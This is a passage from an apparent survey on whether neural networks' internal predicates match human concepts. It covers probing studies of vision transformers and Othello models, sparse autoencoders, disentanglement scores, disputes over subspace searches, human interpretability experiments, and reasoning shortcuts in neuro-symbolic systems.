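Before it can compare objects, a vision transformer has to work out which patches belong together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether pretrained networks encode the relational predicate "X and Y belong to the same object", where X and Y are patches. They left the networks unchanged and trained probes on photographs in which people had outlined the objects. The most successful probe has the form

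P(same object) = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

Here x and y are the lists of numbers for the two patches, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices that differ only in some signs, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Much like an attention head, the probe projects both patches into a smaller space and measures how well they match.

The probe judged whether two patches belong to the same object with 90.2% accuracy on the large version of DINOv2, 84.2% on a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and 82.9% on CLIP, but only 76.3% on MAE. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs of patches belong to different objects. All four networks are vision transformers, so the design alone does not produce the same-object predicate, and the kind of pretraining matters.

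Li and colleagues also tried a linear probe, which has the same additive form as pix2rule's predicates and so would have failed however the network encoded objects. Its much worse performance is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that the network encodes the relation in a form that requires multiplying features of the two patches. Their comparison with a probe that first assigns each patch to a class, such as "car", is more useful. The pairwise probe did better, so the network encodes more than the kind of object. In a picture of three red cars, two of them identical, the middle layers distinguished the cars, while later layers increasingly grouped them together.

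To see whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues shuffled the part that the probe reads among the patches of an image. A standard score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the error on DINOv2's own pretraining task rose from 0.618 to 0.675. However, they say they have not established that this grouping affects performance on later tasks. The result also depends on their assumption that the probe cleanly separates grouping from other features.

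*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) examined what the probe detects. For pairs of patches from the same object, the probe was 97.5% accurate when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% accurate when it covered 64 or more. Distance explains most of this difference. On one set of photographs, the probe's average probability for "same object" fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart, even though both patches in every pair belonged to the same object.

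The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than two objects of different classes. General similarity between the patches accounted for only about half of this gap. The probe therefore responds partly to whether X and Y are close together and partly to whether they are the same kind of thing. These usually agree with whether X and Y belong to the same object, so a probe can score 90% without the predicate quite matching the concept. Singal's results come from a few networks and layers, but the effect of distance appeared with three types of probe and two sets of photographs.

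### The Othello board

A network may also learn a concept that people understand but had not thought to look for. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model trained on move sequences from Othello, a board game with black and white discs. The model learned to continue these sequences with legal moves. The researchers tested whether its activity encoded each square as black, white or empty, even though it had never seen a board.

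*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained model. Linear probes performed close to random, which suggested that the model encoded the board in a complicated way. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that linear probes succeed if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is.

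Algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe can only add multiples of m and t and a constant, and no such sum has the same sign as m × t for all four combinations of m and t. "Black" is therefore related to "mine" in the same way that blue was related to the XOR bit. But "mine" suits the game better, because a legal move must trap the opponent's discs between the player's own, whichever colour the player has.

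The researchers could also control the model's moves by adding vectors to its activity, which shows that the model uses this representation. A model can have a linear representation of the board without using it to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found one in a single-layer model that still chose legal moves about 95% of the time, but changing the representation showed that the model did not use it to choose moves. A model with four layers did use its representation to choose moves.

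Othello is a favourable setting for emergence. The legal moves depend on the whole board, so tracking the board greatly helps a model predict them.

### Single units and sparse features

In all these experiments, researchers chose a concept and trained a probe or a search to find it. Another approach is to start with the network's own parts and ask whether they correspond to concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this for individual units in image-recognition networks, using pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activity was in the top 0.5%, and compared these with the labelled regions for each concept:

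IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

"Network Dissection" counted a unit as a detector for a concept if this score, computed over all the pictures together, exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient. If a unit marked 100 pixels and lamps covered 100 pixels, the unit would pass as a lamp detector with only 8 pixels in common, because 8 divided by the 192 pixels covered in total is about 0.042. Still, in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, human raters found 194 of the 256 units interpretable and accepted the automatic label for 71% of those.

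Bau and colleagues then tested whether individual units matched concepts better than arbitrary directions in the layer did. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activity, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation preserves all the information in the layer, and reversing it afterwards restores the network's original outputs. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

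Concepts therefore lined up with units far more often than they would by chance, although nobody had trained the units to detect them. Locatello and colleagues also used rotation to prove that independence alone cannot identify concepts. Something in the network or its training must have favoured the original directions. One possible cause is that AlexNet's units cannot output negative values, the restriction that rules out many rotations in Zhou and Klindt's theory. Bau and colleagues conclude more generally that interpretability is separate from accuracy, so researchers have to measure it separately.

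Many units still respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are a newer way to split such mixtures. They rewrite a layer's activity x as a sum of directions from a long list, using only a few at a time:

z = TopK(W(x − b)), x̂ = Vz + b

TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, V and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible, and uses no concept labels. Each entry of z is called a feature, and there are usually more features than units in the layer.

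*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that features extracted by sparse autoencoders from the vision model DINOv3 matched labelled concepts in photographs better than principal component analysis and two other standard methods on almost all measures. In pictures of organisms, some features corresponded to anatomical structures. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features can also steer the output of image generators, so some of them have causal effects.

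However, sparse features can divide up the world differently from people. Suppose the only red objects are squares and L-shapes, in equal numbers, and one feature is active for red squares and another for red L-shapes. An object is red exactly when at least one of these features is active, but neither feature alone means "red". As a detector of red, each feature has an F1 score of 0.67, because it has no false positives but misses half of the red objects, while the two combined score 1. Conversely, properties that usually occur together sometimes merge into one feature.

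*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) allows for such splitting by matching each labelled attribute with a small group of features joined by "or". These groups consistently matched the attributes better than single features did. To check that a match was more than a correlation, Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of pictures that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped. With that change, the features matched with "striped belly" should switch on and those matched with "plain belly" should switch off.

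Klotz and colleagues applied this test to sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2. Longer lists of features matched the labels better statistically, but the features tended to respond less reliably to the edited pictures. Lists of moderate length gave the best compromise. They also ran several existing interpretability measures on sparse autoencoders with random weights. Only their own two measures reliably distinguished these from trained ones, so a high score on the others is weak evidence that a feature matches a concept.

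## Which tests can show a match

The four views rest partly on different tests. Cingillioglu and Russo judged a predicate by looking at examples, Shanahan and colleagues plotted the output of whole heads, and Lepori and colleagues intervened on a network's activity. A predicate can pass several such tests without matching the human concept.

### A false match

Suppose half the objects in a dataset are red, and 90% of those are squares. The other half are blue, and 90% of those are L-shapes. A network has a predicate that is true of every square and false of every L-shape, whatever the colour, but a researcher suspects that it means "X is red".

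Looking at examples is the weakest test. If 90% of the objects that make a predicate true are red, the chance that nine picked at random are all red is 0.9⁹, or 39%. The meaning that examples suggest also depends on the dataset. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work in which the examples that most strongly activated a single unit of a language model led to conflicting interpretations on different datasets. Failing to see a pattern in the examples is also weak evidence that the predicate matches no concept, as with predicate 6 in pix2rule.

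An agreement table compares the predicate with the concept's label on many images. For 100 images, it looks like this:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate true | 45 | 5 |
| Predicate false | 5 | 45 |

The predicate agrees with the colour label 90% of the time. If the researcher makes colour and shape independent, with 25 images for each combination of colour and shape, agreement falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

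Correcting for chance does not reveal the problem. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.8, which looks like a good match. The correction does help when a concept is rare. If two objects each get one of 25 colours at random, only 4% of pairs match, so a predicate that is always false agrees with "same colour" 96% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

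Agreement on balanced images is much better evidence, but balancing only rules out properties that someone thought to vary. If every red object is also brighter than every blue one, a brightness predicate still agrees perfectly with "X is red".

Relational predicates can also be checked without labels. "Same colour" must give the same answer when X and Y swap places, and if it holds of X and Y and of Y and Z, it must hold of X and Z. A predicate that breaks either rule doesn't mean "same colour", but obeying both isn't enough to show a match, because "same shape" obeys them too.

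### Decoding and its controls

Probes have the same weakness. If a layer carries only shape, a probe trained on the unbalanced images can still predict colour with 90% accuracy. Testing the probe on balanced images exposes the error.

Other errors come from the analysis itself. In 2009, neuroscience researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe could predict better than chance whether a sentence was positive or negative.

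The obvious control is to run the same probe on untrained copies of the network. Above-chance accuracy is not enough, since Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet. If training made no difference, the probability that the trained network would outscore all 20 untrained copies is at most 1/21, or just under 5%.

Another control tests how much the probe can memorise. The researcher gives each kind of object an arbitrary label and trains the probe to predict these labels instead. If the probe predicts them about as well as it predicts the real concept, its accuracy on the concept may also come from memorising. A simpler probe reduces this risk, but may miss a concept that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

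A probe that passes these controls shows that training made the concept available in the layer, but not that any one predicate matches the concept or that the network uses it.

### Disentanglement scores

Disentanglement scores measure how a set of learned numbers relates to a set of concepts. One of the most common is the disentanglement part of DCI (short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018. The researcher trains a classifier to predict each concept from the learned numbers, and records how much it relies on each number. Suppose there are three numbers and two concepts, with these importances:

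| Learned number | Colour | Shape | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| z₂ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| z₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

To score a number, divide its importances by their total, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. With K concepts, the score is

D = 1 + p₁ log_K p₁ + … + p_K log_K p_K

where 0 × log 0 counts as 0. The score is 1 if the number matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. For z₂, the shares are 0.1 and 0.9, so D = 1 − 0.33 − 0.14 = 0.53. The overall score weights each number by its total importance: (0.8 × 1 + 1.0 × 0.53 + 0.2 × 0)/2.0, or about 0.67.

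A number can have a good score without matching a concept. In the XOR example, predicting colour requires both u and the shape bit s, while predicting shape requires only s. The score for u is 1 because u matters only for colour, yet u alone predicts colour no better than guessing. The mixing lowers the score for s instead, to just 0.08 if the classifier relies equally on both bits to predict colour.

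Scores can also disagree because they measure different things. For each concept, the mutual information gap is the difference between the information carried by the most informative number and by the second most informative. If two numbers both encode colour and nothing else, DCI gives each a perfect disentanglement score, but the gap for colour is zero. Other scores require the researcher to change or fix a factor and observe the learned numbers. Locatello and colleagues attribute the disagreements both to such differences in definition and to how researchers estimate the relation between numbers and concepts. In their experiments, they also could not confirm that greater disentanglement lets later classifiers learn from fewer examples.

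### Removal and intervention

A researcher can test whether a network uses a predicate by fixing the predicate at a constant value and measuring the drop in accuracy. But a drop doesn't show what the predicate means. Suppose a network trained on the unbalanced images labels objects "red" or "blue" using only its shape predicate. It is right 90% of the time, and fixing the predicate reduces this to 50%. The network depends on the predicate to name colours, even though the predicate means "X is a square".

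A network may use a predicate even if disabling it doesn't change the network's behaviour. If a network has two copies of "X is red" and answers "red" when either is true, fixing one copy at false doesn't change its answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination: several pathways are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. Language models can compensate in this way when a researcher disables one of their parts.

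Interventions can test meaning more directly, but the researcher has to check how the input affects the predicate as well as how the predicate affects the answer. In the example, forcing the predicate from true to false changes the answer from "red" to "blue", just as it would with a real colour predicate. Recolouring a red square blue shows that the predicate doesn't represent colour, because it stays true. An interchange intervention can also show this if the source image breaks the link between colour and shape. Copying the predicate from a blue square into a red one leaves the answer at "red", whereas copying a colour predicate would change it to "blue".

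### The dispute over subspace searches

Researchers often use a search such as distributed alignment search to find the direction that carries a concept, as Lepori and colleagues did. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a search can succeed by creating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

They illustrate this with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units and returns x:

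h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit carries x to the output. The first also contains x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it is always 0.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, copying the third unit from the source gives h = (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Swapping values along the direction that points equally towards the first two units also gives the correct output. This swap adds 2 to both units, so h = (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. It picks up the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and passes it on through the second, which is normally inactive.

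Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom met at the park, and Tom threw a ball to" with the name that appears only once, here "Anna". To do so, it uses information about which name came first. The researchers searched for this information in two places. One was a layer that previous work had found to contribute little to the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with 100% meaning no preference on average, and how often the answer changed:

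| What they swapped | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction, without the part that the main later heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

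Swapping the direction in the layer had a considerable effect, even though swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that could not influence the output. All three swaps worked for a second direction, in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues accept that direction as a real representation of name order, so they do not reject the search method.

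In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the method, which several of them had developed. They regard changing only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, not a misleading success. They also point out that the preference measure can exaggerate small effects. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that consistently shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

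Another objection is that removing the ignored part can lead us to reject a correct explanation. Wu and colleagues applied this check to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is the correct direction. After the removal, the swap raised the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remained. By the same arithmetic, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect.

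However, we get these figures only if we leave the direction shorter after removing part of it. If we restore it to length 1, both directions keep their full effect, because this network's output depends on only one direction among the hidden units. The example is therefore a poor guide to how well the check works in GPT-2, where the weights after the layer can act on 768 independent directions.

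The two sides also disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues see these directions as facts about how a network represents information. Inputs naturally vary along directions that later layers partly ignore, so a direction can be faithful even if part of it is ignored. Makelov and colleagues concede that their small network can be described equally validly with the misleading direction as the real one. But they found such directions in GPT-2 even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that the search does not depend on what the layer has learned. This result and the failure of the whole-layer swap make it doubtful that the model normally uses the direction in that layer.

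More flexible searches make the problem worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the usual rotation with a nonlinear but reversible transformation. They proved that, with no limit on its complexity, such a transformation can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs remain distinguishable in every layer.

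They tested this on the four-item task of Geiger and colleagues, in which a network has to compare "w = x" with "y = z". With rotations, swaps became much less successful in the third layer. With the flexible search, they worked almost perfectly in every layer, so the conclusion about where the network represents "w = x" depended on which search was used. Swaps even succeeded more than 80% of the time in a network with random weights. In randomly initialised language models, the flexible search reached 100% on a version of the task with two names.

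The theorem does not guarantee that a search can learn such a transformation from limited data, or that the transformation will work on new inputs. But the experiments show that success on new inputs isn't sufficient evidence of a match. Restricting the search to rotations prevents the extreme cases, but assumes that the network encodes its concepts linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow.

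The critics and defenders recommend many compatible precautions. Combined with the lesson of the false match, they suggest the following controls:

- Test on images where the concept varies independently of other properties, or on pairs that differ only in that concept.
- Fit the probe or search on one set of examples and test it on another. Makelov and colleagues used new names, objects and sentence patterns in the GPT-2 test. Wu and colleagues criticise a second experiment, on factual knowledge, for fitting and testing a direction on the same pair of facts.
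- Repeat the analysis on networks with random weights and with shuffled labels.
- Compare the swap of a direction with the swap of the whole component, preferably at a point such as the residual stream that later computation cannot bypass.
- Report how the result changes with the flexibility of the search, how uncertain it is, and which other explanations fit equally well.

### Do people understand the predicate?

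A predicate may match a named concept on all these tests without helping the people who use it. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested people's understanding directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants saw a target image and an image that a network drew from five numbers. They had to make the two images agree by at least 90% by moving a slider for each number, but could skip a problem after 30 seconds.

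The networks used three kinds of code. One contained the true factors, one came from a variational autoencoder, and one came from an ordinary autoencoder, which mixed the factors most. The experiment used dSprites, whose images vary in shape, rotation, size and position, and Sinelines, whose curves each add a straight line to a sine wave. For each dataset, 15 online participants tried all three codes in random order, with five problems for each. They also rated the difficulty from 1 to 7:

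| Dataset and measure | True factors | Variational autoencoder | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, problems solved | 75% | 51% | 15% |
| dSprites, difficulty | 4.2 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Sinelines, problems solved | 83% | 63% | 34% |
| Sinelines, difficulty | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 |

The order matches the disentanglement scores, so these scores measure something that matters to people. But participants found one of the two variational autoencoders almost as easy as the true factors and the other almost as hard as the ordinary autoencoder, even though the two had similar DCI scores.

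Think-aloud interviews with a few people suggest why. On Sinelines, one participant quickly found separate sliders for the slope and height of the line. On dSprites, a participant worked out that two sliders moved the object diagonally, but found this confusing and had to experiment. The scores did not reflect how much easier the separate slope and height sliders were to use.

Correct predictions don't prove that people understand what a network has learned, or that the network uses the intended concept. In another task, participants saw example images and had to guess whether a hidden number was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time with the ordinary autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors. According to the interviews, participants matched pictures without trying to understand the numbers. This was easy with the autoencoder because its examples were so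 uniform, but one of the true factors was the phase of the wave, whose lowest and highest values look nearly identical.

Ross and colleagues also tested seven networks on handwritten digits, with 15 participants per network. They report that methods known to improve disentanglement on artificial data also made these networks easier to understand. However, they excluded people who solved no problems, which left 88% of participants for one network but only 42% for an ordinary autoencoder that encodes each image as ten numbers. The results therefore probably understate how hard that autoencoder was to understand.

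### Concepts without a human name

People can understand some predicates that have no everyday name. The participant who said a slider moved objects diagonally had no single word for what it did, but could explain it. The Othello researchers had to look for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", but the new labels made sense once they had found them. Even the XOR bit u can be described briefly as true of red L-shapes and blue squares.

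Asking someone for a name is therefore a poor test of whether they have learned such a predicate. It is better to teach the predicate through labelled examples, then ask the person to judge new objects. Someone who guesses will get at least 15 out of 20 right only about 2% of the time. If a simpler property still matches the predicate across the new objects, the learner may succeed by using that property instead. The slider experiment is a more demanding test, because participants have to use what they have learned to produce a particular result. But five problems per network are too few to show much about what people could learn with more practice.

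People probably can't learn some predicates through this kind of teaching. Most ways of dividing the Relations Game's 925 training objects into true and false have no description much shorter than the full list of answers. A person could memorise part of such a list but could not work out the answer for a new object. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research suggesting that people can mentally simulate a model only if it has no more than a handful of interacting parts. By that measure, u is easy to learn, but pix2rule's predicate 23, which has nine conditions, is probably too complicated.

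## Why logical rules do not fix the meaning of their symbols

In the tests above, researchers had to work out what a predicate means. Hand-written rules seem to make this unnecessary, because whoever writes them names the predicates in advance. Marra and colleagues pointed out that a user can trace and correct a system's decisions if it keeps its rules explicit when it runs, instead of using them only during training to penalise inconsistent answers. Engineers can also use the corrections to train the network not to repeat its mistakes.

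These benefits depend on the symbols having the same meanings in the neural and symbolic parts. Marra and colleagues show how this can fail, using a network that classifies images of three handwritten digits. Suppose its only training signal is a rule that the first digit plus the second must equal the third. The network can always satisfy the rule by classifying every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. An explanation of its answers would describe the arithmetic accurately, but would not show how the network classified a 7 as a 0.

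The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned of a related mistake in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers often named parts of their programs after what they hoped these would do, such as UNDERSTAND for a main loop. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could convince anybody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The predicates of pix2rule are numbered, so they already have neutral names, but "pedestrian" is a wishful mnemonic. If we replaced "pedestrian" with "G0034" in every rule and repeated the training from the same random weights, we would get the same network.

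### Counting the solutions to a driving task

A reasoning shortcut is possible whenever the final labels fit more than one meaning of the symbols. Marconato and colleagues make this precise under two assumptions: each image has one true combination of concepts, and the rules give one label for each combination. Let g be the true combination, α(g) the combination that the concept extractor outputs, and β the rules, which turn a combination into a label. The relabelling α is a reasoning shortcut if

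β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data,

but α(g) differs from g for at least one possible combination.

In their driving example, the car must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If we write (1, 0) for a red light alone and (0, 1) for a pedestrian alone, the labels allow the following outputs:

| What the image shows | Label | Outputs that give this label |
|---|---|---|
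| neither (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) |
| red light (1, 0) | stop | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| pedestrian (0, 1) | stop | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| both (1, 1) | stop | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

There are 4⁴ = 256 relabellings in total, and 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them leave every decision correct. One is the intended solution, and the other 26 are shortcuts. In some of these:

- the two symbols swap meanings;
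- "red light" is on whenever the car must stop, and "pedestrian" is never on;
- both symbols are on whenever the car must stop;
- "pedestrian" is on only if the image shows both, and "red light" only if it shows exactly one.

More images would not help, because the count already assumes images of all four situations. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues is about learning without labels, but here the labels and the rule are correct and the data are complete.

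In general, M combinations that share a label can replace one another in M^M ways, so the count grows very quickly with M. Suppose the system also has a symbol for a green light, which the rule ignores. Two combinations now mean "go" and six mean "stop", so 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 relabellings leave every decision correct.

Switching to another kind of neuro-symbolic system doesn't help either. The main kinds handle uncertain symbols differently, but they all give the same label once the symbols are certain. Marconato and colleagues conclude that they share the same shortcuts of this kind.

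### A separate extractor for each concept

Only the intended solution remains if each concept has its own extractor, whose output depends only on that concept. Let a(1) be the output of the red-light extractor when there is a red light and a(0) its output when there isn't, and define b(1) and b(0) in the same way for pedestrians. An image with neither must give "go", so a(0) and b(0) are both 0. An image with only a red light gives the output (a(1), 0), and the car must stop, so a(1) is 1. For the same reason, b(1) is 1.

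This argument assumes that some training images show a red light without a pedestrian and others show a pedestrian without a red light. If the two always appeared together in training, the labels would require only that at least one symbol be on when both are present, so three solutions would fit, including one in which "pedestrian" is never on.

The concepts are easy to separate when each comes from its own image. Suppose a system has to add two handwritten digits, each in a separate image. A network that sees both images at once could output (0, 9) for every pair whose sum is 9. But if the same network f reads each image separately, a pair of identical digits d gives f(d) + f(d) = 2d, so f(d) = d. Training on all pairs therefore determines the meaning of every digit symbol.

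The colour and shape of a single object can't be separated like this, because they affect the same pixels. An extractor that receives an object's colour normally receives its shape as well, so it can also compute the XOR bit that is true of red L-shapes and blue squares. We could give the colour extractor only the object's average colour, but then we would already have chosen what it measures. Separation is easier in the driving task, because a traffic light and a pedestrian usually occupy different parts of a photograph. An object detector could cut them out, but it would already have to recognise both.

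### Correct labels from wrong concepts

A network could still learn the intended meanings by luck or because they are easier to learn. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this happens by training three kinds of system. DeepProbLog computes the probability of each label from the probabilities of the symbols, as in the earlier calculation for the car. The Semantic Loss penalises a network when its symbols and labels contradict the rules. Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth instead of probabilities.

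Marconato and colleagues used complete training data for two of their tasks. One was to tell whether the number of 1s among three bits was odd, and the other was to add two digits from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each system, they trained networks until 30 of them fitted the labels almost perfectly. On the first task, all of these networks had learned a shortcut. On addition, the share that had learned one was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When they separated the concepts, the share fell to zero in every case.

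The success with bits also depends on how many there are. If the same extractor reads each of three bits and reverses them all, an odd number of 1s becomes even and an even number becomes odd, so the answer no longer matches the label. With two bits, reversing both leaves the answer unchanged, so this one shortcut remains even though each bit is read separately.

Separation also failed when the training data were incomplete. In another version of the addition task, training included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. If 4 and 8 appear only with each other, for example, a network can read 4 as 5 and 8 as 7, since both pairs add up to 12. Marconato and colleagues measured the accuracy of labels and concepts with F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

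| Task and system | Labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete addition, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Incomplete addition, Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Incomplete addition, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Real driving scenes, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

Guessing one of ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so concept scores near zero mean that the networks consistently mistook the digits for other digits.

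The driving scenes come from BDD-OIA, a dataset with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The result on these scenes is harder to interpret, because a system with a label score of 71.4 also makes ordinary mistakes. But training with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the label score to 68.2, so the images contained information about the concepts that DeepProbLog had not needed. For some actions, DeepProbLog gave the same combination of symbols whatever the true combination was.

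### When the system also learns the rules

In these experiments, people supplied correct rules. A system that also learns its rules, such as pix2rule, has even more freedom in what its symbols mean. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls an unintended solution of this kind a joint reasoning shortcut. The term excludes harmless differences, such as using the symbols in another order, if the learned rule accounts for them.

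One of their tasks is to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. Even with the correct rule, a network can replace each even digit with 0 and each odd digit with 1, because this doesn't change whether the sum is odd. They count 64 shortcuts in a small version of the task with the digits 0 to 4 if the rule is fixed, and about 100,000 if the system also learns the rule.

Bortolotti and colleagues compared DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, with a model that learned both its concepts and its rule from the final labels. Both processed each digit or object separately. To score the learned concepts, the researchers first matched them with the true ones as well as possible, so a low score doesn't just mean that the symbols were in a different order. To score a learned rule, they gave it the true concepts and checked its answers. The third task used computer-generated images of a few objects,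 which a logical formula sorted into three classes. These are the F1 scores, again out of 100:

| Task | Rule given: labels | Rule given: concepts | Rule learned: labels | Rule learned: concepts | Rule learned: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Is the sum odd? | 99 | 43 | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Objects in three classes | 99 | 25 | 99 | 19 | 1 |

On the first task, which has no shortcuts, the second model learned both the digits and the rule of addition without being given either. So final labels can be enough to determine the meaning of the symbols. On the other tasks, it predicted most labels correctly but learned neither the intended concepts nor the intended rule. Having the correct rule helped DeepProbLog only partly.

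### What goes wrong later

As Marconato and colleagues acknowledge, a reasoning shortcut does no harm if the only aim is to predict correct labels that comply with the rules. It causes problems when someone relies on the symbols having their intended meanings.

Suppose engineers move the car's concept extractor into an ambulance, which in an emergency may pass a red light but must stop for pedestrians. They only have to change the rule, which is one of the main attractions of a neuro-symbolic system. But if the extractor turns on "red light" for every danger and never turns on "pedestrian", the ambulance will drive on when there is a pedestrian in the road. Of the 27 solutions that made no mistakes in the car, 15 would cause this error in at least one situation. Another eight would never endanger a pedestrian but would sometimes stop the ambulance unnecessarily at a red light. The remaining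 four would always decide correctly.

The extractor can also confuse a new concept with an old one. If engineers train the car further with a rule about stop signs, the extractor may learn to treat stop signs as red lights, because both require the car to stop.

Rules that a system learns can also fail on new data. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a model to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, but left out all pairs in which the first digit is even and the second odd. The model could succeed on the remaining pairs by reducing each digit to 0 (even) or 1 (odd) and subtracting the second from the first. On the missing pairs, this gives −1 instead of 1. The model's label score was 99 on the kinds of pair it had seen and 1 on the missing pairs. Labelling every digit in the training data raised the score on the missing pairs only to 40, because the learned rule could still be wrong. That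 score reached 97 when they also trained the rule on the true digits.

The problem also affects explanations and formal proofs, as in the earlier example of a car whose "pedestrian" symbol never turns on. In neuro-symbolic verification, a trained concept extractor defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and that extractor may come from another company. If it has swapped its symbols for pedestrians and red lights, a proof that the car always stops for pedestrians actually shows that it always stops for red lights.

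### Shortcuts as symmetries

"Red light or pedestrian" means the same as "pedestrian or red light", so the two symbols can swap meanings without changing any decision. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) study such symmetries in general. They ask whether a set of rules allows only one assignment of meanings to symbols, and mainly consider assignments that use each meaning exactly once.

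Suppose a network has sorted images of digits into four groups, A, B, C and D, and the system must work out which digit, 0 to 3, each group represents. The rules are A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. Group A can be any of the four digits, which determines D, and then B can be either of the two that remain. That gives eight solutions, only one of which is correct. The two rules have no group in common, so each pair can change without affecting the other.

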